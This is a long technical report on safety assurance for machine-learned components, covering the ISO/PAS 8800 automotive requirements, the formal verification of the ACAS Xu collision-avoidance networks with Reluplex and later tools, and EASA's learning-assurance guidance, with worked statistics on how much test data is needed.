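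Hawkins's own example, a stop-sign detector, has this weakness. He starts with a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, considers the frame rate, the braking distance and how many detections the car needs before it acts, and concludes that the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. He gives neither the permitted number nor the calculation. A detector could meet the 95% requirement by finding 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and missing the other completely, in which case the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. SMIRK's clustered misses suggest that this danger is real.

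### Requirements that allow for the glare

The developer of the imaginary classifier should set the limit per approach. Testing a limit of one failure in 10 million directly would take about 30 million red lights without a failure, by the same formula as for failure-free miles. A second source of information would make the testing manageable. Suppose the traffic light also sends its state by radio, and the message fails to arrive once in 1,000 approaches. Sunlight does not affect radio, so it is reasonable to multiply the two failure rates, provided the developer has looked for shared causes, such as a map that assigns the car to the wrong light. The classifier can then miss one red light in 10,000 and the limit is still met.

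The developer can give half of that allowance to low sun. Since low sun affects one approach in 1,000, the classifier may fail in one such approach in 20, and in one in 20,000 of the others. Requirements on the data and model follow from these limits:

- The test data must consist of whole approaches, because single frames cannot show whether failures cluster. They must come from junctions that do not appear in the training data.
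- The test data must include at least 60 separate approaches with low sun behind the light. If the classifier passes all of them, the developer has 95% confidence in the limit of one in 20. The other limit takes about 60,000 approaches.
- The model must recognise red in at least one of the five frames in 95% of low-sun approaches, and it must report "unknown" instead of "green" when the image is washed out.

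These requirements address only missed red lights. The car also brakes if just one of the five frames wrongly shows red, so a false-red rate of 1% per frame could make it brake at as many as one green light in 20, with traffic behind it. Requiring two red frames instead of one would reduce the false stops but increase the misses.

### Data, design and the argument

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that under ISO/PAS 8800 safety work shifts its focus from the implementation to the data and tools. This is a sensible response to the traceability problem, since a developer can at least link a requirement to particular images. Hawkins reports that developers must analyse each dataset for gaps that could violate a safety requirement, find their causes, specify countermeasures and trace every dataset requirement to a requirement on the AI. They must also maintain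 the datasets as they learn more from testing and use.

Hawkins illustrates this with his stop-sign detector, which is meant for British roads. The data are about 52,000 images of German roads, taken with a different camera. He argues that the camera is comparable, and he removes the signs that do not exist in Britain. Heavy rain is too rare in the images, so he adds synthetic examples. He uses generative AI for rain and glare and simple mathematical models for fog, and has people check a sample of the AI-generated images.

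The verification set also contains altered images. If the same programs simulate bad weather in both sets, the detector may learn to handle artificial rain and pass the test but still perform poorly in real rain. Separating the people who build the model from those who test it, as Hawkins does, would not prevent this.

His performance measure has a similar problem. He combines missed signs, false detections and position errors into one score, mean average precision, and requires at least 0.90. The score summarises performance over a range of confidence thresholds, but a car uses only one, so a detector could reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs at the car's threshold. Hawkins says developers must justify the link between the score and the original requirements, but providing that justification is most of the difficulty.

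The requirement on false detections is also very lenient. Its wording is awkward, but it seems to allow a false stop sign in up to 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, that would be one every three or four seconds on average, so safety would depend heavily on the software that combines the frames.

When designing the system, developers must justify their choice of AI technology and argue that their measures are effective. They must also check whether differences between the development computer and the one in the car affect safety, since engineers often compress a network to fit the car's hardware. An annex to ISO's August 2024 draft lists possible measures, including redundant components, detection of unfamiliar inputs, training for robustness and monitoring of the environment. If the AI still doesn't meet its requirements, or meets them only under some conditions, its developers must report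 this to the people responsible for the whole vehicle. Those people could then, for example, keep the car away from junctions that face the setting sun.

All this work supplies evidence for an assurance argument, the part of a safety case that covers the AI. The specification includes an example of such an argument and sections on how to combine numerical targets with qualitative reasoning. The draft's example uses "assurance claim points", places where developers justify confidence in an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. In the traffic-light example, if there were a claim point where the two failure rates are multiplied, the developer would have to explain in writing why the failures can be treated as independent.

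After release, developers must collect data from the field, assess new risks and periodically re-evaluate the argument. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) notes that insufficiencies discovered in operation lead to new safety requirements. The life cycle also allows for retraining, after which the new model is validated and approved again before it goes into cars. Waymo's school-bus update did not stop the violations, which shows why a retrained model needs new evidence.

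### Criticisms and early use

ISO/PAS 8800 sets no acceptable error rate. ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed process or product requirements, so the document focuses on principles for building a safety argument specific to each project. This is a fair reason to leave out numerical limits, because a limit that suited a stop-sign detector would make no sense for a battery model.

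It is less convincing as a reason for leaving out the step from vehicle to component. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* criticises the specification for assuming that somebody has already divided the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI. The paper says that nobody has done this for Level 3, where the car drives itself but a person must take over when asked. In the traffic-light example, that division required assumptions about how often red lights occur, how often running one injures somebody and how failures cluster. A developer who gets these assumptions wrong can meet every later requirement and still build a dangerous car.

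The result therefore depends heavily on the developer's argument and on whoever reviews it. Even SMIRK's reviewers missed a discrepancy, and a commercial project would have far more documents to compare.

ISO/PAS 8800 also gives little guidance on particular kinds of model. ISO states that it concentrates on machine learning in general and does not focus on the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks, although these now process the images from most cameras in cars. Its method works best for a component with a clear output, such as the colour of a traffic light. An end-to-end driving model, which turns camera images directly into steering and braking, may have no such output to test.

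ISO/PAS 8800 also covers "value alignment", which it defines as AI behaviour that is "aligned with human values and with the expected human intent of the system". The suggested methods are adversarial testing, robustness testing, an ethical framework, value specification and reward modelling. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a study by the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, finds this treatment too brief for language models. Reward modelling, for instance, mostly takes place at the company that trains the model, so a carmaker that buys a finished model has little control over that process. Value specification may amount to a written instruction telling the model how to behave, which nobody has shown to be reliable enough for a car.

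Still, engineers have begun to use the specification, and some like it. *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace* (Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2025), a talk at a European Space Agency conference, praises it for treating AI as more than an add-on to conventional methods. The published examples, such as the battery model and Hawkins's stop-sign detector, show that developers can follow the steps for a single component, but not that cars developed this way crash less often. It is too early for accident data to show that. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) acknowledges that gaps remain before assurance for AI-based systems can match that for conventional ones.

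### The revision and related documents

On 10 February 2026, ISO moved the specification to stage 90.92, "to be revised". It originally planned a new two-part specification but is now preparing full international standards instead. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects under the title *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will cover definitions and concepts. Part 2 will contain general requirements for any AI technology, and later parts can add detail for specific methods such as machine learning. Those later parts could answer the complaint about particular kinds of model, but general requirements for every technology are unlikely to include error rates. Registration comes at the start of drafting, so carmakers will probably be using the 2024 text for some time.

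ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2024), a draft of ISO/TS 5083, covers the design and testing of a complete automated driving system. One of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems, so the developer of a driverless car would use both documents, while the developer of a battery model would not need ISO/TS 5083.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives general guidance on AI in safety functions for any industry. It grades each use by the task the AI performs and by how well existing safety standards suit the technology. Existing standards such as ISO 26262 are sufficient for Class I technology. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts many of TR 5469's ideas to cars but does not use its grades. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes guidance in a new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which has the same main title as TR 5469 and appears to be its successor.

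## Neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance and what was proved about them

The evidence for learned components in cars comes from samples, such as miles driven, test images and simulated crossings. For a small enough network, a mathematical proof can provide stronger evidence because it covers every input in a stated range. The best-known proofs of this kind are about a set of networks designed to keep drones from hitting other aircraft.

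### Advice from a table

Large airliners must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. The FAA is developing a family of successors called ACAS X. ACAS Xa, the version for crewed aircraft, gives vertical advice, such as "climb" or "do not descend". ACAS Xu, the version for drones, can also advise turns.

The designers of ACAS X compute the advice in advance. They treat an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the next situation depends on the current one and the action taken, with known probabilities. Each action a in each situation s gets a score:

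Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

R is the immediate reward, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the flight. The sum runs over the situations s′ that could follow, weighted by their probabilities P, and assumes the best action a′ in each. A computer can fill in the scores by working backwards from the moment of a possible collision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 1,000 points for a near-collision and 1 point for an alert. If flying straight on carries a 1% risk and turning a 0.1% risk, the expected penalties are 10 for flying straight on and 2 for turning, including the alert, so turning scores better. If the risks are 0.05% and 0.01%, the expected penalties are 0.5 and 1.1, so flying straight on scores better.

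In flight, the system looks up the situation and gives the advice with the best score. Because its sensors are imperfect, it averages the scores for each piece of advice over several possible situations, weighted by how likely each situation is.

### From two gigabytes to three megabytes

ACAS Xu's table for turn advice has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. For each combination of inputs, the table holds five scores, one for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and four for weak turns (1.5 degrees per second) and strong turns (3 degrees per second) to the left or right.

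Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) explain in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the table was too large for older aircraft computers. The full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing situations where the scores vary smoothly cut it by a factor of 180, which still left 120 million situations and 600 million scores, or more than 2 GB. Older computers would need it to be below about 120 MB, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. In 2016 Kyle Julian and others had therefore proposed training a neural network to reproduce the table.

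Their single network had about 600,000 weights and needed 2.4 MB. It chose different advice from the table in 2% of situations, while decision trees of up to 100 MB differed in more than 6%. The task was difficult partly because the best two scores are often close, so a small error can change the advice. Julian and colleagues therefore trained the network with a heavier penalty for errors that lowered the score of the best advice or raised the score of another.

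The single network took 50 times as long as the table to produce advice. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the vertical time. Only one has to run at a time, and it needs just the five remaining inputs. In 10 million simulated encounters, the final networks had a near-collision rate of 1.45 per 10,000, against 1.47 for the table, but they reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did.

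These networks are much better specified than a pedestrian detector, because the table gives the intended answer for 120 million situations. But real sensor readings fall between those situations, and simulations can't try every possible reading.

### How Reluplex finds a proof or a counterexample

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a program that can check a whole range of inputs at once. It works on networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which add up their weighted inputs and output the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A unit is "active" when it outputs the total and "inactive" when it outputs zero.

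Once the state of every unit is fixed, the network is a set of linear equations, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, can determine whether they have a solution within given limits. But each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, too many to check one by one. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in the worst case.

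To check a property, the user uses Reluplex to search for a counterexample, an input that violates the property. If Reluplex shows that none exists, the property holds for the whole input range.

A tiny network from the paper shows how this works. It has one input x and two ReLUs. The first receives x, the second receives −x, and the output y is the sum of theirs. (This makes y the absolute value of x, although the paper describes it as always equal to x, which is true only when x is not negative.)

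Suppose somebody claims that y stays below 0.5 whenever x is between 0 and 1. Reluplex looks for a violation, so it requires y to be at least 0.5:

1. It starts with every value at zero. This breaks the requirement on y, so it raises y to 0.5.
2. The two units' outputs must now add up to 0.5, so it sets the first unit's output to 0.5.
3. That unit's input is still zero, which breaks the ReLU rule. Reluplex raises it to 0.5, and x must then be 0.5 as well.
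4. The second unit now receives −0.5 and outputs zero, as it should. Everything is consistent, so x = 0.5 is a counterexample.

Reluplex lets a unit violate the ReLU rule temporarily, then tries to repair the violation. It splits the unit into its active and inactive cases only if the repairs keep failing, and no splits were needed here.

Suppose the claim is that y stays below 1.1 whenever x is between −1 and 1. A violation is an x in that range for which y is at least 1.1. Splitting both units gives four cases.

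| First unit | Second unit | Possible x | Output y | Can y reach 1.1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | 0 to 1 | x | No, it is at most 1 |
| Inactive | Active | −1 to 0 | −x | No, it is at most 1 |
| Active | Active | 0 | 0 | No |
| Inactive | Inactive | 0 | 0 | No |

Every case fails, which proves the claim for all the infinitely many values of x in the range.

Reluplex also tightens the limits on each value as it runs. If x had to be between 0.2 and 1, the first unit would always be active and the second always inactive, leaving only one case. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting into cases on about 10% of the units often determined the state of all the others.

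### What Reluplex proved about the 45 networks

Katz and colleagues tested ten properties, some on nearly all the networks and others on just one. The times in the table are totals for the networks on which Reluplex reached an answer.

| | Situation | Required behaviour | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 |
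| 2 | Same as 1 | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 | 23 |
| 3 | Intruder just ahead and approaching | Advise a turn | Proved for 42 | 7.8 |
| 4 | Intruder just ahead, flying the same way but slower | Advise a turn | Proved for 42 | 3.5 |
| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right turn | Proved for 1 | 5.4 |
| 6 | Intruder sufficiently far away | Clear of conflict | Proved for 1 | 50 |
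| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Undecided for 1 | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left | Weak left or clear of conflict | Refuted for 1 | 11 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right | Strong left turn | Proved for 1 | 28 |
| 10 | Intruder far away | Clear of conflict | Proved for 1 | 5.5 |

Reluplex checked 171 combinations of a network and a property. It proved that the property held in 130, showed that it failed in 36, and left 5 undecided. The computing took about ten days, excluding attempts that timed out. Earlier tools could handle only networks about a tenth of the size.

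The counterexample to property 8 was a real error. The network disagreed with the table, as simulations had already suggested, and Katz and colleagues said retraining would correct it. They judged the 35 refutations of property 2 acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice even when the intruder is far away. This may be reasonable, but it means the fault was in the property rather than the networks.

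Katz and colleagues also tested robustness. A network is robust to within δ at an input x if it gives the same advice for every input whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. They tested one network at five inputs with five values of δ. For the first input, a change of 0.05 could alter the advice, but Reluplex proved that a change of 0.025 could not. Individual checks took between a second and four hours. They proved robustness for all inputs at once only on small networks.

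All these results are slightly uncertain because Reluplex rounds numbers in its calculations. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding errors but did not claim to have ruled out a false proof.

### Near-collisions between two moving aircraft

Each of the ten properties concerns a single piece of advice. In flight, the drone turns as advised, which changes the network's next inputs, and the network gives new advice a second later. Engineers call this a closed loop. *Reluplex* left the proof that following the advice prevents collisions to later work, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that such a proof was still missing.

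Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to provide one. They made the task as easy as they could by assuming perfect sensors, immediate compliance with the advice, ideal turns, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed. A safe system should at least pass under those conditions.

They worked backwards from near-collisions, in which the aircraft have lost their vertical separation and are less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They divided all such situations into about 1.3 million groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft could have been one second earlier and ran the networks to find which of those positions would have produced the advice that led to the group. They repeated this step, going back one second at a time. If any chain of positions reaches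 back beyond 60,760 feet, where the system starts to operate, an ordinary encounter can end in a near-collision; otherwise, the system is safe.

Bak and Tran rounded the positions, speeds and headings before giving them to the networks, to make the number of checks finite. The method therefore proves safety only for a system that includes the rounding. It can still find failures in the original networks, because each failure can be replayed without the rounding.

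The search usually found a failure within a minute, and the original networks failed too. In one case, the network advised a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to get out of the way. In a more worrying case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind. The drone was already moving out of the other aircraft's path, but the network turned it back, causing a near-collision that wouldn't have happened without the system.

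Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. That is at least 590 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof is of little use for most drones. They found another failure in the original networks at 964 feet per second.

These failures are rare. When Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters with both aircraft at the same height, an average of 17 per batch ended in a near-collision. If the vertical separation was shrinking, most batches of that size contained none, so testing would easily have missed the problem. The failures show that the networks do not always prevent a near-collision, even under ideal conditions. They do not show that the networks are worse than having no system, or worse than the table, which Bak and Tran did not test. The networks were also an early prototype, and a wider operating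 range might fix the first case.

### Why the proved properties did not add up to safety

Property 3 shows how large the gap can be. Reluplex proved that all 42 networks tested advise a turn when an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet ahead and approaching, with both aircraft flying at 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds, they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the drone sideways by less than 25 feet in that time, so the advice comes too late to help. If the aircraft are at the same height, they will pass within 500 feet of each other whatever the network advises.

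More properties of the same kind would not necessarily close the gap, because none of them describes how the aircraft move. If a useful property holds at one second, it must also hold at the next. For example, suppose the network's advice always leads from a situation in which the drone can still avoid a near-collision to another such situation. By induction, a drone that starts in one of these situations will always be in one, however long the encounter lasts. Defining the set of these situations requires a model of the aircraft's motion.

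A similar property, called "safeability", requires that the system never give advice that leaves no safe advice to give later. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, report that an earlier check of VerticalCAS, a simplified neural-network imitation of ACAS Xa, found thousands of violations. They built a network that cannot violate their version of the rule. It blends several predictors, and whenever the rule forbids certain advice, the predictors that could still choose it get zero weight. Ordinary networks broke the rule for about 0.2% of inputs, while theirs never did and was about as accurate. The guarantee still depends on a correct calculation of which advice is unsafe.

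Other researchers have proved safety for the whole loop in simpler cases. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs for VerticalCAS and its horizontal counterpart. These proofs may be consistent with the thousands of violations, since a network can give bad advice in situations that the aircraft never reach. According to Bak and Tran, the horizontal proof fixed both aircraft's speeds and used smaller networks. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) suggests using Reluplex to prove what a network does in certain regions of its input, then using a second tool to prove properties of the whole system with those results as assumptions.

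*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic for reasoning about software and motion together. The formula P → [α]Q means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of α, which can contain both a control program and the differential equations for the vehicle. Researchers used a theorem prover based on this logic to verify the table form of ACAS X. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also mentions this work.

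Even such a proof rests on assumptions about the world. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) list three in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*: the system knows where the relevant objects are, the designer knows what everyone involved might do, and the model of their motion is accurate. Bak and Tran's assumption that the intruder never turns is an example of the second, and the proof no longer applies if a real pilot turns.

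### How large a network can be

Verification tools have improved greatly since Reluplex, and an annual competition compares them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed that year on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks 13 tools, with α,β-CROWN, from a team led by the University of Illinois, in first place.

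α,β-CROWN starts by calculating limits on the output for a whole range of inputs, rather than with separate cases. In the two-unit network, for x between −1 and 1, the first unit's output is never more than (1 + x)/2 and the second's is never more than (1 − x)/2. These limits add up to 1 whatever x is, which proves in a single step that y stays below 1.1. In larger networks, the limits are often too loose to settle the question. The tool then splits the problem into parts and calculates tighter limits for each.

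The 2026 problems include the ACAS Xu networks, which have about 13,000 weights each, and a vision transformer, an image model related to language models. They also include VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights, more than 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. VGG-16 is a better guide to the scale of current tools than Reluplex's 300 units, but the tools may not be able to answer every question about a network that large. The time limits for each set of questions may total no more than six hours. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem. They also had to tighten the rules on counterexamples, because rounding can determine whether an input close to the boundary violates a property.

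The main obstacle to verifying vision models is now finding a property worth proving, rather than the size of the model. SMIRK's pedestrian detector has 7.5 million weights, far fewer than VGG-16. A typical question in the competition is whether a classifier gives the same answer when every pixel of one image changes by up to a small amount. A proof of this kind could show that SMIRK's detector still finds the construction worker in a given image if the image becomes slightly noisier. It would not cover a different worker, or the same worker one step to the left, because even one step changes many pixels by far more than the permitted amount.

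ACAS Xu avoids this problem because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "an intruder within 1,800 feet" as an inequality, which nobody can do for "a pedestrian" using pixels. Fulton and colleagues suggest proving more limited properties, such as object permanence, meaning that an object continues to exist while out of sight. This would be valuable because Uber's, Cruise's and Waymo's software all lost information about people it had already detected. But object permanence concerns a sequence of images, and Fulton and colleagues say that proving it would require more advanced tools.

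Frontier models are even harder to verify. The largest open models have about a trillion weights or more, thousands of times as many as VGG-16. Even with a fast enough tool, developers would need a mathematical definition of a harmful answer, and the same words can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. A proof about single answers also wouldn't cover what happens over time when a model uses tools, because it acts on computers and people, whose responses become its next inputs. Bak and Tran could describe two aircraft with a few equations, but nobody has comparable equations for everything a frontier model might affect.

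## EASA's learning assurance and neural-network landing guidance

A runway in a camera image is as hard to define in pixels as a pedestrian, so nobody can prove that a network will always find the runway. EASA, the European aviation regulator, has therefore based its guidance for learned components largely on data and statistics. Developers have to show that their data cover the conditions in which the network will be used, and measure how often the trained network fails on images it has not seen. EASA worked out much of this approach between 2019 and 2021 with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up developing neural-network flight software.

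### A camera that finds the runway

The first of their two joint studies ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and used visual landing guidance as its test case. Large airports guide landing aircraft with radio beams, but many small airfields lack the equipment. Visual guidance uses a camera on the aircraft and needs no equipment on the ground.

The network estimates whether each camera image contains a runway and where the runway's four corners are. Conventional software then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners and the runway's known dimensions, and uses a filter to combine successive positions so that one bad image has little effect. Daedalean's *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (2021), a report for the FAA, covers the network, the conversion to a position, the filter and the runway tracking separately.

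Small errors in the image can cause large errors in the calculated position. Consider a runway 30 metres wide, seen by a camera whose pixels each cover a thousandth of a radian. From 3 km away, the near end of the runway is about 10 pixels wide, and an error of one pixel changes the calculated distance by roughly 300 metres. From 300 metres away, the same error changes it by about 3 metres. A requirement for the network therefore has to depend on distance, because an average error over all images would be a poor guide to the error at any particular moment of the approach.

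Daedalean tested the system in flight in poor daylight, on steep approaches and during sharp rolls. According to AVweb, it performed well and detected, from almost 5 km away, a runway that was not in its training data. This is encouraging, but one unfamiliar runway is weak evidence of how the network would perform on others.

### The W-shaped process

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left side runs down from the requirements to the code, and the right side runs up through the tests that check each stage. Machine learning adds an intermediate product, the trained model, which developers should verify before writing the software that will run it on the aircraft. EASA and Daedalean therefore joined two Vs into a W.

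*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. First published in 2021, it reports on the second joint study, which used a camera that detects other aircraft. The runway examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Step | What developers do | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Allocate system requirements to the learned component | Set the largest permitted corner error at each distance |
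| Data management | Collect, label and divide the data | Mark the corners in images from many airfields |
| Learning process management | Choose the metrics, candidate models and selection strategy before training | Decide to compare models by their worst corner error |
| Model training | Train the candidates and pick the best on validation data | Keep one of twelve networks |
| Learning process verification | Evaluate that model on separate test data and study its failures | Find that it misses runways covered in snow |
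| Model implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | Round the weights to save memory |
| Inference model verification and integration | Check speed, memory use and accuracy on that computer | Repeat the corner tests |
| Independent data and learning verification | Check that the data meet the requirements and that developers used them correctly | Discover one airfield in both the training and test data |
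| Requirements verification | Test the component and then the whole system | Fly approaches |

The second V exists because a model can change when it is implemented on the aircraft. Rounding a weight from 0.1234 to 0.125 has little effect by itself, but a network has millions of weights and the errors can add up. Cima and colleagues consider it fundamental that the model keeps the performance it showed on the development computer.

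Aviation Today's *Second EASA Joint Report Explains Key Elements* (2021) says the first study established that using neural networks in safety-critical avionics is technically feasible. After the second, Cima and colleagues reported that the two projects had investigated every step of the W-shaped process. These are modest conclusions. Neither study certified a product, and a disclaimer in the second report warns readers not to expect any approval based on it. A regulator also takes an obvious risk when it writes guidance with a company that may later seek its approval, though Cima and colleagues point to compatible findings in a separate white paper from the DEEL project's certification workgroup.

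They thought a developer could show that the network will fail about as often in flight as it did in the tests, provided the images in flight come from the same distribution as the test images. They therefore call checking that inputs fit this distribution an essential prerequisite. The developer can do this with a monitor that flags unfamiliar images, such as SMIRK's autoencoder, which rejected some pedestrians. The same mistake would usually do less harm in a landing system. If the monitor rejects a good image of a runway, the pilot loses the guidance and can climb away for another attempt, whereas confident guidance towards the wrong place is much more dangerous.

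### What Issue 02 asks for

EASA published its first guidance, for AI that assists people, in December 2021. The second version, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (Issue 02), followed on 6 March 2024. It is a 283-page concept paper with no legal force. EASA can refer to it in a Certification Review Item, a document used to settle a question in a single certification project. The paper's worked examples include Daedalean's runway network and an automatic taxiing system from Boeing.

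Learning assurance, the central term in EASA's guidance, means planned and systematic actions to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. Developers must also show that the resulting model meets its requirements, handles disturbances and generalises well enough to new inputs.

EASA grades applications by how much authority people give to the AI. Issue 02 of its concept paper covers Levels 1 and 2 and leaves Level 3 for later. The descriptions below follow mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the opening chapters of EASA's next concept paper. The examples are imaginary.

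| AI level | Division of work | Landing example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | AI improves what the pilot perceives | Outlines the runway on a display |
| 1B | AI helps the pilot decide | Advises the pilot to abandon the landing |
| 2A | AI acts towards the pilot's goal, and the pilot can override it | Flies the approach under supervision |
| 2B | AI and pilot share a goal and an understanding of the situation | Works out a new approach with the pilot when the wind changes |
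| 3A | AI has full authority, and a person can step in when alerted | Lands a cargo drone with a supervisor on the ground |
| 3B | AI has full authority and nobody is involved | Lands the drone alone |

These levels are separate from the Design Assurance Levels (DAL), which depend on the harm a failure could cause. A display that outlines the runway is Level 1A in both clear weather and fog, but in fog the pilot may have nothing else to rely on, and a false outline could be catastrophic. EASA adjusts the number and depth of its objectives to the risk.

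Since developers can't trace a network's weights to requirements, they define the conditions the network must handle. EASA uses "operational domain" for the conditions of the whole system and "operational design domain" (ODD) for those of the learned component. For the runway network, the ODD would include the distance and angle of approach, the height of the sun, visibility, and the type and condition of the runway. According to mefby, EASA calls these two domains a "proxy" for traceability. The proxy is fairly weak, because tracing a line of code to a requirement explains why the line exists, while placing an image inside the ODD shows only that the network should handle it.

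The data objectives partly make up for this. Developers must specify how complete, accurate and correctly labelled the data have to be, then verify that the data meet those requirements. The hardest part is covering the whole ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA wants evidence that the ODD contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small boxes to measure how densely the data fill each one. Ten conditions with five ranges each produce nearly 9.8 million (5¹⁰) boxes. A set of 38,000 images would leave at least 99.6% of the boxes empty. Developers can merge conditions that don't affect each other, as SMIRK's testers did when they settled for covering every pair of values, but they then have to justify ignoring the larger combinations.

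Bezzecchi and colleagues, who compared the European and American approaches, describe several objectives for the learning process. Developers must choose performance metrics and test the model against them on independent data. They must document every change made between the training computer and the aircraft, and show that none degrades the model. If they want credit for the training software, they must qualify it as a tool. They must also keep records that link the delivered model to its dataset and training run.

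EASA also requires explainability, and distinguishes two kinds. Engineers and accident investigators need technical information about how the model reached a result. Pilots need information they can use in flight, such as an outline drawn over the camera image that they can compare with the view outside. For engineers, Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the output. A heat map can show that the network relied on the runway markings, but not what it will do when snow hides them. Where developers cannot fully understand the model, EASA expects additional safety measures. It also expects the system to record data for monitoring and accident investigations.

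At first, EASA excluded learned components at DAL A and B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. It also excluded any component not trained offline by supervised learning. Supervised learning uses examples labelled with the right answers, and "offline" means that the model is frozen before use. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the exclusion of DAL A and B to limited experience with machine learning and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. They add that a developer may not claim a lower level for a network merely because it is one part of a larger system.

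### What 38,000 images can prove

One objective, LM-04, calls for quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises. The simplest such bound comes from an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Test a fixed model on n independent samples and give each a score between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the network puts a corner in the wrong place and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the average test score is off from the model's true average by ε or more is at most

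2e^(−2nε²)

Setting this equal to δ, the chance of error the developer is willing to accept, and solving for n gives

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 99.9% confidence, δ is 0.001 and ln(2/δ) is about 7.6. An error margin of 1% then needs about 38,000 samples. If the network gets 0.5% of them wrong, its true failure rate is below 1.5%. A margin of 0.01% needs about 380 million samples, because making the margin 100 times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data.

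The formula does not include the size of the network, so the result holds for a model of any size. But the model has to be fixed before anyone looks at the test results. If developers test k models on the same samples and keep the best, its score may be partly due to chance, so ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2k/δ). With 100 models, the number of samples required rises from 38,000 to 61,000. Cima and colleagues allow developers to evaluate several models on the test set, but warn that doing so without careful control invalidates the guarantee.

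The same correction shows why developers need separate test data. Training in effect selects one model from all those the weights could represent. If each weight is a 32-bit number, a network with W weights has 2^(32W) possible versions. Replacing k with that number adds about 22W to the logarithm, so a 1% margin based on the training data alone would require roughly 110,000 images per weight, or 110 billion for a network with a million weights. More refined measures of a model's complexity can give smaller figures, but a fixed test set still needs far fewer images.

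Hoeffding's inequality also requires more samples than necessary when failures are rare, because it must hold even for a model that fails half the time, whose test results vary most by chance. If a network makes no mistakes in testing, about 69,000 samples are enough to show, using the failure-free formula applied earlier to road miles, that its failure rate is below 0.01% with the same 99.9% confidence.

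All these figures assume that the samples are independent, but successive video frames, like those of the traffic light, are not. A camera that records ten images a second collects 38,000 in just over an hour, enough time for about 21 three-minute approaches. If conditions hardly change during an approach, the developer effectively has 21 samples, and the error margin is 43% rather than 1%.

In *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance*, a talk on EASA's 2021 draft, Brat describes how his team at NASA found that a classifier looked far more accurate than it was when tested on images taken moments after its training images. They divided the video into blocks, assigned whole blocks to training or testing, and discarded the images at the edges. This removes near-duplicates across the two sets, but a claim about airfields the network has never seen needs a stricter division, with no airfield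 in both sets. The number of airfields then matters more than the number of images.

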